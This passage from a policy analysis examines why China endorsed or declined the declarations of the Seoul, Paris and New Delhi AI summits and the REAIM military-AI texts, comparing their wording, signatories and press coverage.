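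The safety institutes may also explain why China didn't endorse the statement. CSIS described them as spreading among "advanced democratic countries", and the leaders had agreed on their network the day before the ministers met. According to the UK government's programme, the first session on 22 May was for presenting the institutes' work and discussing how to set norms for safe AI. In the Ministerial Statement, the ministers say they want "actionable items" to implement the priorities discussed on the first day. By signing, China would have endorsed follow-up work to a meeting it hadn't been invited to, and its Initiative opposes exclusive groups. But India and 16 other countries were in the same position and signed. They may have minded less, since none of them had made opposition to such groups part of its declared AI policy in quite the way China had.

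A more practical version of this argument is that China had no institute to send, but other countries did not treat an institute as a condition for signing. Bhatti lists only six countries and the EU as having set up such bodies, so most of the endorsing countries had no national institute. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that even in 2026 Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", because many ministries and agencies have a stake in the subject. In 2024 it would have been unclear which of them could promise to share datasets or agree on testing guidelines. But Tse told ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyber-attacks, and any of these could have counted as another "relevant institution" under paragraph 1.6.

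Neither the human rights wording nor the scientific report discussed at the summit seems likely to explain why China did not sign. The Ministerial Statement refers to human rights law "in accordance with each state's obligations" and to AI's potential for protecting rights, but China had accepted comparable passages at Bletchley. The statement also supports further work on the report led by Yoshua Bengio, to which China had agreed to contribute. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, said that the governments at the summit had unanimously welcomed the interim version. If she was right, China welcomed the report even though it did not sign the statement.

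Diplomacy could also have influenced China's decision, but events shortly before the summit do not clearly show how. American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva that month. South Korea's foreign minister had also met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, on 13 May, and both sides reaffirmed the importance of their relationship, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

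Another possibility is that the Chinese delegation couldn't get approval in time. A text that mentions weapons, testing and company regulation would concern several ministries, and the summit came only six months after Bletchley. But no source reports such a delay, and New Zealand signed the Bletchley Declaration late, which suggests that a government could have asked for more time if it needed it. China doesn't appear to have joined the Ministerial Statement afterwards.

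The network and the thresholds may have mattered together. Endorsing the Bletchley Declaration had brought China prestige and required very little of it. In Seoul the leaders had already issued their declaration, and signing the ministers' text would not have admitted China to the institutes' network. China would have taken on some work on thresholds and gained less prestige than it had at Bletchley. A government could refuse those terms without strongly objecting to any particular paragraph, and it would then have little to explain in public.

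## Paris 2025: China endorses and the United States declines

The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for the French summit, but the Paris statement of 11 February 2025 doesn't mention thresholds. China endorsed it along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the French president's office (*Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population*, 2025). The United States and Britain, which had endorsed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign.

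Newspapers gave totals of 60 or 61 signatories, partly because the French were still correcting the list that day. They removed Montenegro and a second mention of Sweden, according to The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Paris list. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but for these four the list shows only that they are absent.

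### Zhang Guoqing's visit

Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau, attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) announced the trip on 7 February, saying it was at the host's invitation. Three days earlier, Fortune (2025) had named a different vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, as the expected envoy. Beijing had apparently decided to send a vice-premier before it decided which one.

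On 10 February, the day before the signing, Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, according to China's State Council (2025). He said China took part in AI governance "in a highly responsible manner", as NewPages' *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* reported, and cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. He also asked other governments to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits widely and improve global governance, according to China Daily. These statements were general enough that China could have made them without intending to sign.

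That evening Zhang spoke again, at a dinner for leaders in the Élysée Palace, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, walked out. Worldcrunch reported that Vance left just before Zhang began, but the Telegraph, as cited in Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, reported that he left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". A French journalist who was there thought Vance had heard the speech as an attack on everything Trump stood for. If the Telegraph's version is right, Zhang was using the visit to contrast China with Washington the night before China signed, although a Chinese vice-premier would normally praise the UN anyway.

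The Chinese government otherwise kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events. The Chinese announcement that attracted the most interest in Paris was a new AI safety network presented by research institutions.

### What China endorsed

The Paris statement has much more UN-centred language than the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Its list of existing initiatives begins with the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The signatories also reaffirm their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both UN projects.

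The same list includes the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU and the G7's Hiroshima Process, and China belongs to none of these. China had not been asked to sign the Seoul leaders' text, which backed the Hiroshima code of conduct. Paris is therefore better evidence that Beijing can accept a mention of Western-led work in a text that puts the UN first, although "acknowledging" that work commits a government to very little.

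The statement uses the language of development throughout. The signatories want to make AI more accessible, narrow digital divides and help developing countries build their own capacity. They also want to avoid "market concentration", which is close to the Initiative's complaint about technological monopolies. National governments keep plenty of freedom, since countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and the passage on open AI models allows for each country's own rules. The Seoul ministers had been less accommodating of such differences.

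The last paragraph of the Paris text also names China's 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of four events at which the signatories look forward to following up their commitments. Either China secured this mention or France included it to please Beijing. The Seoul text had offered China no comparable reward. By signing in Paris, dozens of governments, including Japan, Canada and every member of the EU, treated a Chinese event as part of the international calendar.

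The declaration contains few practical commitments. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI, meaning AI tools and data developed for general benefit. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs. They also promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to reliable information. The declaration does not ask governments to test or restrict AI models. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said a draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

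China is not among the platform's nine founders, who include France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It therefore endorsed a text that launched a project it hadn't joined, which weakens the idea that being outside the institutes' network was enough to keep it from signing in Seoul. But the two projects are not very alike, since the platform offers money and technical help and has several African founders, while the institutes' network was mostly Western.

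Two passages in the Paris statement complicate simpler accounts of what Beijing objects to. The signatories describe the summit's approach as one that will enable AI to be "human rights based", and they list human rights law, humanitarian law and gender equality among the subjects that need global reflection. In *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, published by Dayton Daily News, the Associated Press called China's signature "a surprise move" in view of its human rights record. The signature is less surprising given that the Bletchley Declaration contains similar language. Xinhua repeated the phrase "human rights based" in its report on the signing, which China Daily published as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025).

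China has thus twice endorsed references to human rights, so such references are an even less likely reason for its absence in Seoul. The Paris text doesn't define a human rights based system or make anyone responsible for checking compliance. China might well respond differently to a text with a treaty obligation or a monitoring body.

In the second passage, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". This sentence was in the draft of 30 January and remained in the final version, which China endorsed. If Beijing had stayed off the ministers' list because it rejected the Seoul meeting as a whole, it would have had an obvious reason to ask for the sentence to be removed or to refuse the text. It may still have had narrower objections. The signatories do not name the Ministerial Statement or take up its plan for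 thresholds, so a government could dislike that plan and still sign.

The signatories also "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. This was easy for China by then. According to Geopolitechs, two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had just joined Zhipu AI in the safety pledge that companies made in Seoul.

### Why the United States and Britain declined

Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained why it had not signed, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vance's speech that morning was the closest the US came to an explanation. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias", and attacked the EU's rules on privacy and social media. The Paris statement imposes no regulations, so the speech is better evidence of the administration's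 general attitude than of its objection to the statement.

The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the Trump administration had pushed to remove the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". RUSI cites another Times report, from the summit's first day, that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk but keeps the other two subjects. CSIS also reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism.

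These accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other and with the administration's conduct elsewhere, including the withdrawal it had already begun from the Paris climate agreement. If they are right, some of the wording that made the statement attractive to China made it unattractive to the United States, and the two governments could have given opposite answers without reacting to each other.

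A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street said, "This isn't about the US". Its spokesman said he was not aware of the American position, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

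Many people didn't believe this. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had called the United States an "unignorable force" the day before, and heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cited some reports that Britain was unwilling to oppose the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. However, PYMNTS reported that a British government source mentioned specific wording that Britain had been unable to change.

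The declaration's lack of firm language on national security, which Britain complained about, was convenient for China. Firmer language would have raised the questions about testing and dangerous capabilities that ministers had begun to address in Seoul, and Britain might then have signed while China hesitated. The British case also shows how hard it is to establish a government's motives. Britain gave an official reason within hours, to a free press that could ask follow-up questions, and observers still disagreed about whether it was the real one.

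### Which decision came first

China signed the declaration and the United States didn't. Beijing could have signed to embarrass Washington only if it knew or expected, when it made its decision, that the Americans would refuse. No published source gives the date of that decision, but dated reports narrow down what Beijing could have known.

A nearly complete draft existed by 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and Transformer published it in full the following week. It already included the UN references, the development language and the mention of the World AI Conference. The final text differs only in small ways, such as a footnote that ties "multistakeholder dialogues" to an earlier UN process on the information society. Beijing could therefore have judged the wording well before the summit, and France had accommodated Chinese interests before Washington's objections became public.

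But Transformer's article also predicted that the Trump administration would probably not sign. Chinese diplomats were surely following the summit closely, so from the first week of February they could have expected the United States to refuse.

On 8 February, people involved in the summit told Reuters that a communiqué with both American and Chinese signatures was under negotiation and would be a major achievement, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025). They would not say whether any government had objected. This suggests that the organisers thought China might sign while they still hoped the United States would, but it does not show that China had promised to.

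The American objections were public by Monday 10 February. Kyle told Politico that day that Britain was still negotiating, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Before the leaders met on Tuesday morning, the press reported that neither the United States nor Britain would sign the text "as it stands", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* (2025). Vance began speaking at 10:50, according to the journalist David Sanger's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*. Vance warned other countries against partnering with "authoritarian" regimes while Zhang sat a few yards away. The list of signatories, published by early afternoon, included China but not the United States.

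China's signature therefore became public at about the same time as the American refusal, and at least a day after the press had reported Washington's objections. By then, Zhang's delegation almost certainly knew that the United States would probably stay out. The delegation could still have changed its mind that morning, as could other countries. Cambodia is missing from an early English version of the list of signatories but appears in the French one. The Élysée said that countries could join in the hours after the summit.

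China probably agreed to the statement in principle before 10 February and then saw no reason to reconsider. The text had hardly changed since January, and a vice-premier was an unusually senior person to send to a summit whose statement Beijing might reject. This is an inference, and a French or Chinese document could disprove it.

According to Geopolitechs, Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese participants, and many had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. Their surprise makes a carefully planned attempt to exploit a transatlantic quarrel look less likely. But they may have had no part in the decision to sign, so it is weak evidence of what Zhang's superiors expected.

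The American refusal may still have made signing more attractive to Beijing, even if it was not the reason China signed.

### How Chinese state media told it

Xinhua's report on the signing named China in its first sentence, then described the statement's contents. The comparison with the United States became more prominent over the following days. China Daily contrasted Zhang's appeal for shared benefits with Vance's promise that American technology would remain the world's "gold standard". By 14 February, China Daily (2025) was quoting analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), a comment in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, made the same contrast on 1 March.

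The foreign ministry had made part of this argument before the result was known. On 10 February its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China opposed "drawing ideological lines" and overstretching the idea of national security, according to Newsday (2025). He was responding to efforts in the United States to restrict the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the phrase comes from the 2023 Initiative. Beijing would have used this language whatever Washington did in Paris, but the US refusal gave Chinese newspapers a much better example to illustrate it. When China was missing from the list of endorsing countries nine months earlier, China Daily did not mention it.

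## New Delhi 2026: China and the United States both endorse

On 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he named both China and the United States among them. France had hoped for both countries' signatures. The Indian government also pointed out that earlier summits, including Paris, had failed to reach a consensus.

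China was therefore one of the original endorsers. It isn't clear whether China was already on Vaishnaw's list the day before or was one of the names he was waiting for. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that he spoke that day of a "huge consensus" but declined to give details of the text.

The list continued to grow after the summit, reaching 91 names by 24 February. *ニューデリー宣言（概要）*, a summary of the declaration by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still gives 91 for 25 February. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia is the only one of these missing from a 24 February list reproduced by the Cyber Research Institute (赛博研究院), a Chinese research body. Reports of 86 signatories usually leave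 out the two organisations.

The final list of endorsers includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran. Of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

### What the signatories accepted

The declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras", and each comes with at least one project or document. The signatories promised little, as the declaration's verbs show.

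| Theme | Project or document | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses of AI | Take note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Recognise its development |
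| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Take note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Take note of both |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook |

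In diplomatic language, "taking note" of something means acknowledging it without necessarily approving of it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Even the guiding principles in the last row, which the declaration describes most favorably, have "voluntary" in their title.

Much of the text is about access to AI. The signatories want AI resources to be more affordable so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". They see a use for open-source applications "where appropriate", and want more training for workers and public officials. They will look for a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty", and the Charter respects national laws. These positions are close to those in China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

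The word "democratic" was also easier for China to accept than it would have been in Seoul. Leaders there wanted to protect "democratic values", but in New Delhi the word refers to making AI widely available.

The declaration does not mention the United Nations, human rights, frontier AI, capability thresholds or the earlier summits, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. In the passage that comes closest, on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Some press summaries overstated what the text covers. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) listed health care, ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the declaration refers to none of these.

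People at the summit did discuss severe risks. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which covers dangerous-capability thresholds, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that loss of control and national security risks had come up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but not in the official outcome.

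The companies' promises also no longer included thresholds. In Seoul, AI developers had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back models that exceeded them. In New Delhi, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, they agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The summit therefore does not show whether China would now accept the kind of promise it stayed away from in Seoul.

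The omissions also suited the United States. The declaration leaves out most of the wording that the Trump administration had reportedly disliked in Paris, and its only passage on the environment is a mild one about AI's demand for energy and natural resources. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, noted that the language on security and industry-led measures matched the administration's positions. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, recalled in his speech that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion in Paris "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The declaration largely made that shift. Brookings suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to cooperation, provided it remains voluntary.

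China, by contrast, lost several things it had been given in Paris, including the references to the UN, market concentration and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The head of the Chinese delegation still promoted the conference in his speech, IAPS reports. The declaration doesn't clearly include China's complaints about technological monopolies and restrictions on supply chains. The signatories say only that removing unspecified "structural barriers" to research infrastructure can help science.

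The declaration's wording suits Washington better than Beijing, but that doesn't prove American negotiators asked for the omissions. India wanted as many signatories as possible and could have left out the disputed subjects before anyone objected. DGA Group, a consultancy, sees the absence of the word "inclusivity" as a sign of unresolved disagreement but doesn't attribute the omission to a particular government.

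### A text settled before the summit

The declaration that India published on 21 February is almost word for word the draft that the Council of the EU circulated to member governments on 10 February. None of the changes affects the meaning. India corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", replaced an American spelling with a British one and added a comma. It also deleted the blank for the number of countries on the list, which kept growing.

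The Council called the draft "revised" in its cover note, so at least one earlier version existed. Governments must have negotiated the substance before 10 February, six days before the summit opened.

Speeches in New Delhi therefore had no effect on the wording, which had been stable for at least ten days when Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on 20 February. The identical wording also supports Vaishnaw's explanation that he delayed publication to collect more names, because a last-minute quarrel over a paragraph would probably have changed the text.

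If India sent China the same draft at about the same time, Beijing had roughly a week to consider it before the Lunar New Year on 17 February. Officials could have approved the endorsement before the holiday and before Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, who led the delegation, spoke in New Delhi. But the draft doesn't show when they approved it or whether they had already asked for changes. An earlier version might show whether the text ever mentioned the UN or human rights, and comments on it might show who wanted those references removed.

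There is some evidence of Chinese involvement in the preparations. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was the Chinese expert in the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. According to the university's Institute for AI International Governance, where he is vice dean, he joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and on "the Summit's final documents" (I-AIIG, 2026). The institute credits its account to China's science ministry, which gives the account some official weight.

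Liang's group covered the theme with the warmest wording in the declaration, the principles that "would guide us". There is little basis for crediting him with that phrase, because I-AIIG doesn't describe his recommendations and experts from other countries also worked on the documents. But his role makes it harder to argue that China simply endorsed a finished Indian text.

### Who represented China

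Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. China's envoy to Bletchley had held the same post, while its envoy to Paris was a vice-premier, a much higher rank. According to I-AIIG, officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended, and Chen met separately with other governments and international organisations. Wang Jingyu, an I-AIIG researcher, joined the delegation and took part in a side event on frontier AI safety.

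Some other accounts describe a much weaker Chinese presence. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described China as "all but absent". DGA Group wrote of a "limited Chinese presence", in contrast with the more visible Americans and their allies. IAPS found that the Chinese delegation was smaller than in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements.

The accounts are compatible if they describe different parts of the event. The New Delhi summit was partly a trade fair, open to the public at first, with hundreds of thousands of visitors. Few visitors would have noticed a handful of Chinese officials at a plenary session and in private meetings, particularly if most Chinese companies and researchers had stayed at home. I-AIIG mentions no launch comparable to that of the Chinese AI safety network in Paris, although its account comes from a ministry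 with an interest in presenting China as an active participant.

The Lunar New Year is a good explanation for the low turnout. It is China's main family holiday, and many people who might otherwise have attended would have been reluctant to travel. IAPS offers the holiday only as a possible reason. It also mentions reports from before the summit that China planned to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. If those reports were right, Beijing had intended to keep a low profile anyway.

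The holiday is a less convincing explanation for Chen's rank. China had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley in November, when no holiday conflicted, so the vice-premier in Paris may have been the exception. Relations with India could also have influenced the choice, although India's consul general in Shanghai, quoted by NDTV, saw China's participation as a sign that relations were improving.

China sent a small delegation but did not boycott the summit. India had formally invited China by late December, according to Indian media reports cited in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025). Beijing could have used the holiday as a polite excuse to send only embassy staff, but it sent a vice-minister and endorsed the declaration. In Seoul it had joined the ministers' discussions but had not endorsed their statement, so China's level of participation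 is a poor guide to whether it will endorse a summit's declaration.

### What Chinese officials and commentators said

Chen spoke two days before India published the declaration. According to I-AIIG's summary, he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative and said countries had to deal with AI's risks together. He also said China wanted to work with others to carry out a UN resolution on AI capacity-building and to support AI development in the Global South. IAPS adds that he spoke about the benefits of open-source AI. He did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China was trying to establish.

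Chen mentioned the capacity-building resolution by name, but it isn't in the declaration. If the text had been settled by 10 February, he knew this when he spoke. China thus made the case for the UN in its own speech but endorsed a declaration that left that case out.

I-AIIG published its account on 28 February, a week after the declaration appeared, without mentioning China's endorsement. After Paris, by contrast, the foreign ministry publicly praised China's signature. Beijing may have said something similar about New Delhi elsewhere, but this account came from the ministry that led the delegation and would have been an obvious place to say it.

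State media were more enthusiastic. CGTN (2026) said that more than 80 nations had significantly expanded efforts to distribute the benefits of AI fairly by signing the declaration. It described a summit at which developing countries challenged the "algorithm hegemony of Silicon Valley", and argued that the Chinese and Indian approaches could help emerging economies avoid "Western-centric ethics". It didn't mention that China and the United States had both signed the declaration, though the US signature complicates this argument.

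The Cyber Research Institute did mention both the Chinese and American endorsements in the title of its commentary, which calls the declaration an important milestone. The commentary describes a shift from a narrow focus on safety to voluntary safety measures combined with innovation, and concludes that the text gives equal weight to development and security. The Chinese delegation had asked for this balance at Bletchley. The declaration doesn't contain that formula, however, so the institute was restating the result in familiar Chinese policy language. Its account of the shift is also close to that of MeriTalk, which it names as a source, so supporters of both governments could evidently find something to like in the text.

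Other Chinese commentators were more interested in India than in the declaration. According to IAPS, they generally saw the summit as India's attempt to improve its position in AI, and argued that energy constraints and a shortage of skilled people would prevent it from competing directly with China. They could also point to an Indian university that had exhibited a robot dog made by the Chinese firm Unitree as its own. None of this suggests they saw the declaration as a concession by Beijing or a commitment that might later constrain China.

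### Does a cheap endorsement reveal anything?

Endorsing the declaration required very little of China, which did not have to change a law, test a model, spend money or report to anyone. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration had no concrete commitments, and Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public.

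A sceptic could therefore object that the endorsement reveals no preference. If China would have signed such a text whether it cared most about vague wording, development, its relations with India or its image abroad, the signature gives no reason to favour one of these motives over another. The long list of signatories strengthens the objection. If Russia and Ukraine could both sign the same text, signing it probably reveals little about either country's policy.

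But governments do sometimes refuse non-binding declarations. The United States and the United Kingdom turned down the Paris statement, and China had earlier stayed off the Seoul ministers' statement, which was voluntary but asked for more. IAPS counts delegates from more than 100 countries at the New Delhi summit, compared with 90 countries on the final list of endorsers, though some of the missing governments may never have replied.

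The American refusal in Paris shows that a government can object to wording even when it has no practical consequences, but not that China would have felt equally free to refuse in New Delhi. The Trump administration is openly hostile to global governance of AI, so staying out of the Paris statement suited its policy. China presents itself as a supporter of multilateral cooperation and a champion of developing countries. Rejecting a text on access to AI from the first of these summits held in a developing country would have been awkward for Beijing, especially with the United States among the endorsers, and might well have done it more harm than signing.

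Liang's work on the documents is slight evidence to the contrary. Sending an expert to several rounds of consultations takes more effort than agreeing to be listed, which suggests that someone in Beijing cared about the result.

The endorsement is more useful as evidence of what China doesn't insist on. China joined the United States in accepting a declaration that mentioned neither the UN nor the Shanghai conference. If Beijing normally makes one of these things a condition of signing, it waived that condition in New Delhi. The best available explanation is that the declaration required so little that China had no need to bargain. It might bargain much harder over a declaration that required something of it.

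## China's answers to other AI texts

Four months after the ministers' meeting in Seoul, China declined to endorse another AI text there, this one on military uses. This is one of several further cases from the summits on military AI, the United Nations, the G20 group of large economies and a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron held in November 2026.

| Text | Date | China | United States |
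|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
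| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN vote on the panel's members | February 2026 | In favour | Against |
| G20 innovation ministers' statement | September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed, as host |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Did not sign; no public record of an invitation | Took part, did not sign |

### The military summits

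The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, before the civilian series began. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 states that agreed to the summit's Call to Action, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) puts the number above 60 and describes the text as "modest".

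In the call (REAIM 2023), the signatories recognise that AI offers armies great opportunities and carries risks, "many of which we cannot foresee to date", and mention worldwide concern about unreliable systems. According to Sterling, human rights experts complained that the text was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill without human intervention, or the danger that AI might escalate a conflict. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the call requires little of its signatories.

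At the summit, China's envoy, Tan Jian, recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. CGTN reported that Tan also said China had already sent the UN two proposals, one on regulating military uses of AI and one on strengthening AI's ethical governance. China endorsed the summit's call even though it had these reasons to prefer a different venue. In February 2023, then, Beijing would accept a Dutch and South Korean initiative outside the UN as long as the text was mild. The United States presented its own framework for military AI at the same summit, and China did not join the states that later endorsed it.

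China clearly refused to endorse the Blueprint for Action at the second summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Of the 96 countries represented, 61 signed it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. China's government delegation joined a ministerial-level dialogue on the closing day but "ultimately chose not to support the blueprint", according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Russia's absence from the list of signatories means much less. The hosts left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

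The evidence that China refused is better here than for the ministers' statement in May. The press mostly overlooked China's missing signature then, but in September it made headlines, including that of Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Nobody involved seems to have replied that China had never had the chance to sign.

The Blueprint was more specific than the call China had endorsed 19 months earlier. Its signatories said military AI must comply with applicable national and international law, and humans must stay involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. DW reports that they also added a passage on preventing terrorists and other non-state actors from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. Like the similar passage in the ministers' May statement, this one is unlikely to explain the refusal, because China supports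 the existing UN rules against such proliferation.

China did not say why it had not signed the Blueprint. When reporters asked about it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had attended by invitation and explained its principles there. She pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative and promised that China would remain open and constructive, according to VOA.

#### The passage on nuclear weapons

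Most of the press coverage concerned one sentence in the Blueprint, in which the signatories called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (as shortened by Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media (2024) connected China's refusal with the White House's earlier disclosure that Beijing had been reluctant to make a nuclear commitment. This sentence therefore seems to be why China refused the Blueprint.

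Two months later, however, Xi Jinping accepted a similar commitment when he met President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing is therefore unlikely to have rejected the Blueprint because it opposed human control of nuclear weapons in principle.

China may still have disliked the wording. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while the full sentence in the Blueprint covers every action critical to informing or carrying out that decision. This could include the analysis of satellite images or early-warning data, where AI is obviously useful to armed forces. A government that keeps its nuclear command system secret could accept the Lima sentence but refuse the Blueprint's broader one.

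The settings also differed. In Lima, Xi made a joint statement with the American president, which confirmed China's standing as the other great power in AI, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of more than 60 names on a text that others had drafted. Beijing may also have changed its policy between September and November. All of these accounts fit the two episodes, but China may instead have refused the Blueprint over some other paragraph.

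#### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and neither China nor the United States endorsed its text, the Pathways to Action. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 signatories, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Both earlier REAIM texts had more support.

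The signatories committed to 20 principles. According to Dawn, they agreed that humans should be responsible for AI-powered weapons, armed forces should have clear chains of command, and governments should share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". The principles also cover risk assessment, testing and the training of personnel. The version published by REAIM (2026) starts with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better, and then covers the risks. The principles were more demanding than the Hague call, but the national security exception let a cautious government limit what it shared.

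Delegates told Reuters that some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. That tension might explain the absence of a few European countries and perhaps the American decision, but it hardly explains China's. US interest had already declined by then. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* noted before the meeting that the United States would not lead the discussions as it had at earlier summits.

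China endorsed the first and vaguest REAIM text, at The Hague, but did not endorse the two more detailed ones that followed. The newspaper Dawn says that the endorsers at The Hague and Seoul excluded China, which is true only of Seoul. This mistake could give readers the impression that China has never endorsed a REAIM text, and it hides the one change in China's behaviour across the series.

This may be partly because, by the time of the A Coruña summit, governments that preferred the UN had an alternative to REAIM. When China signed in The Hague, the UN General Assembly had not yet adopted a resolution on military AI in general. In December 2024, it adopted one proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM. Russia and North Korea voted against it, but China did not. The Assembly's discussions, which Just Security calls more formal and more inclusive of states than REAIM,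 were due to begin in Geneva in June 2026.

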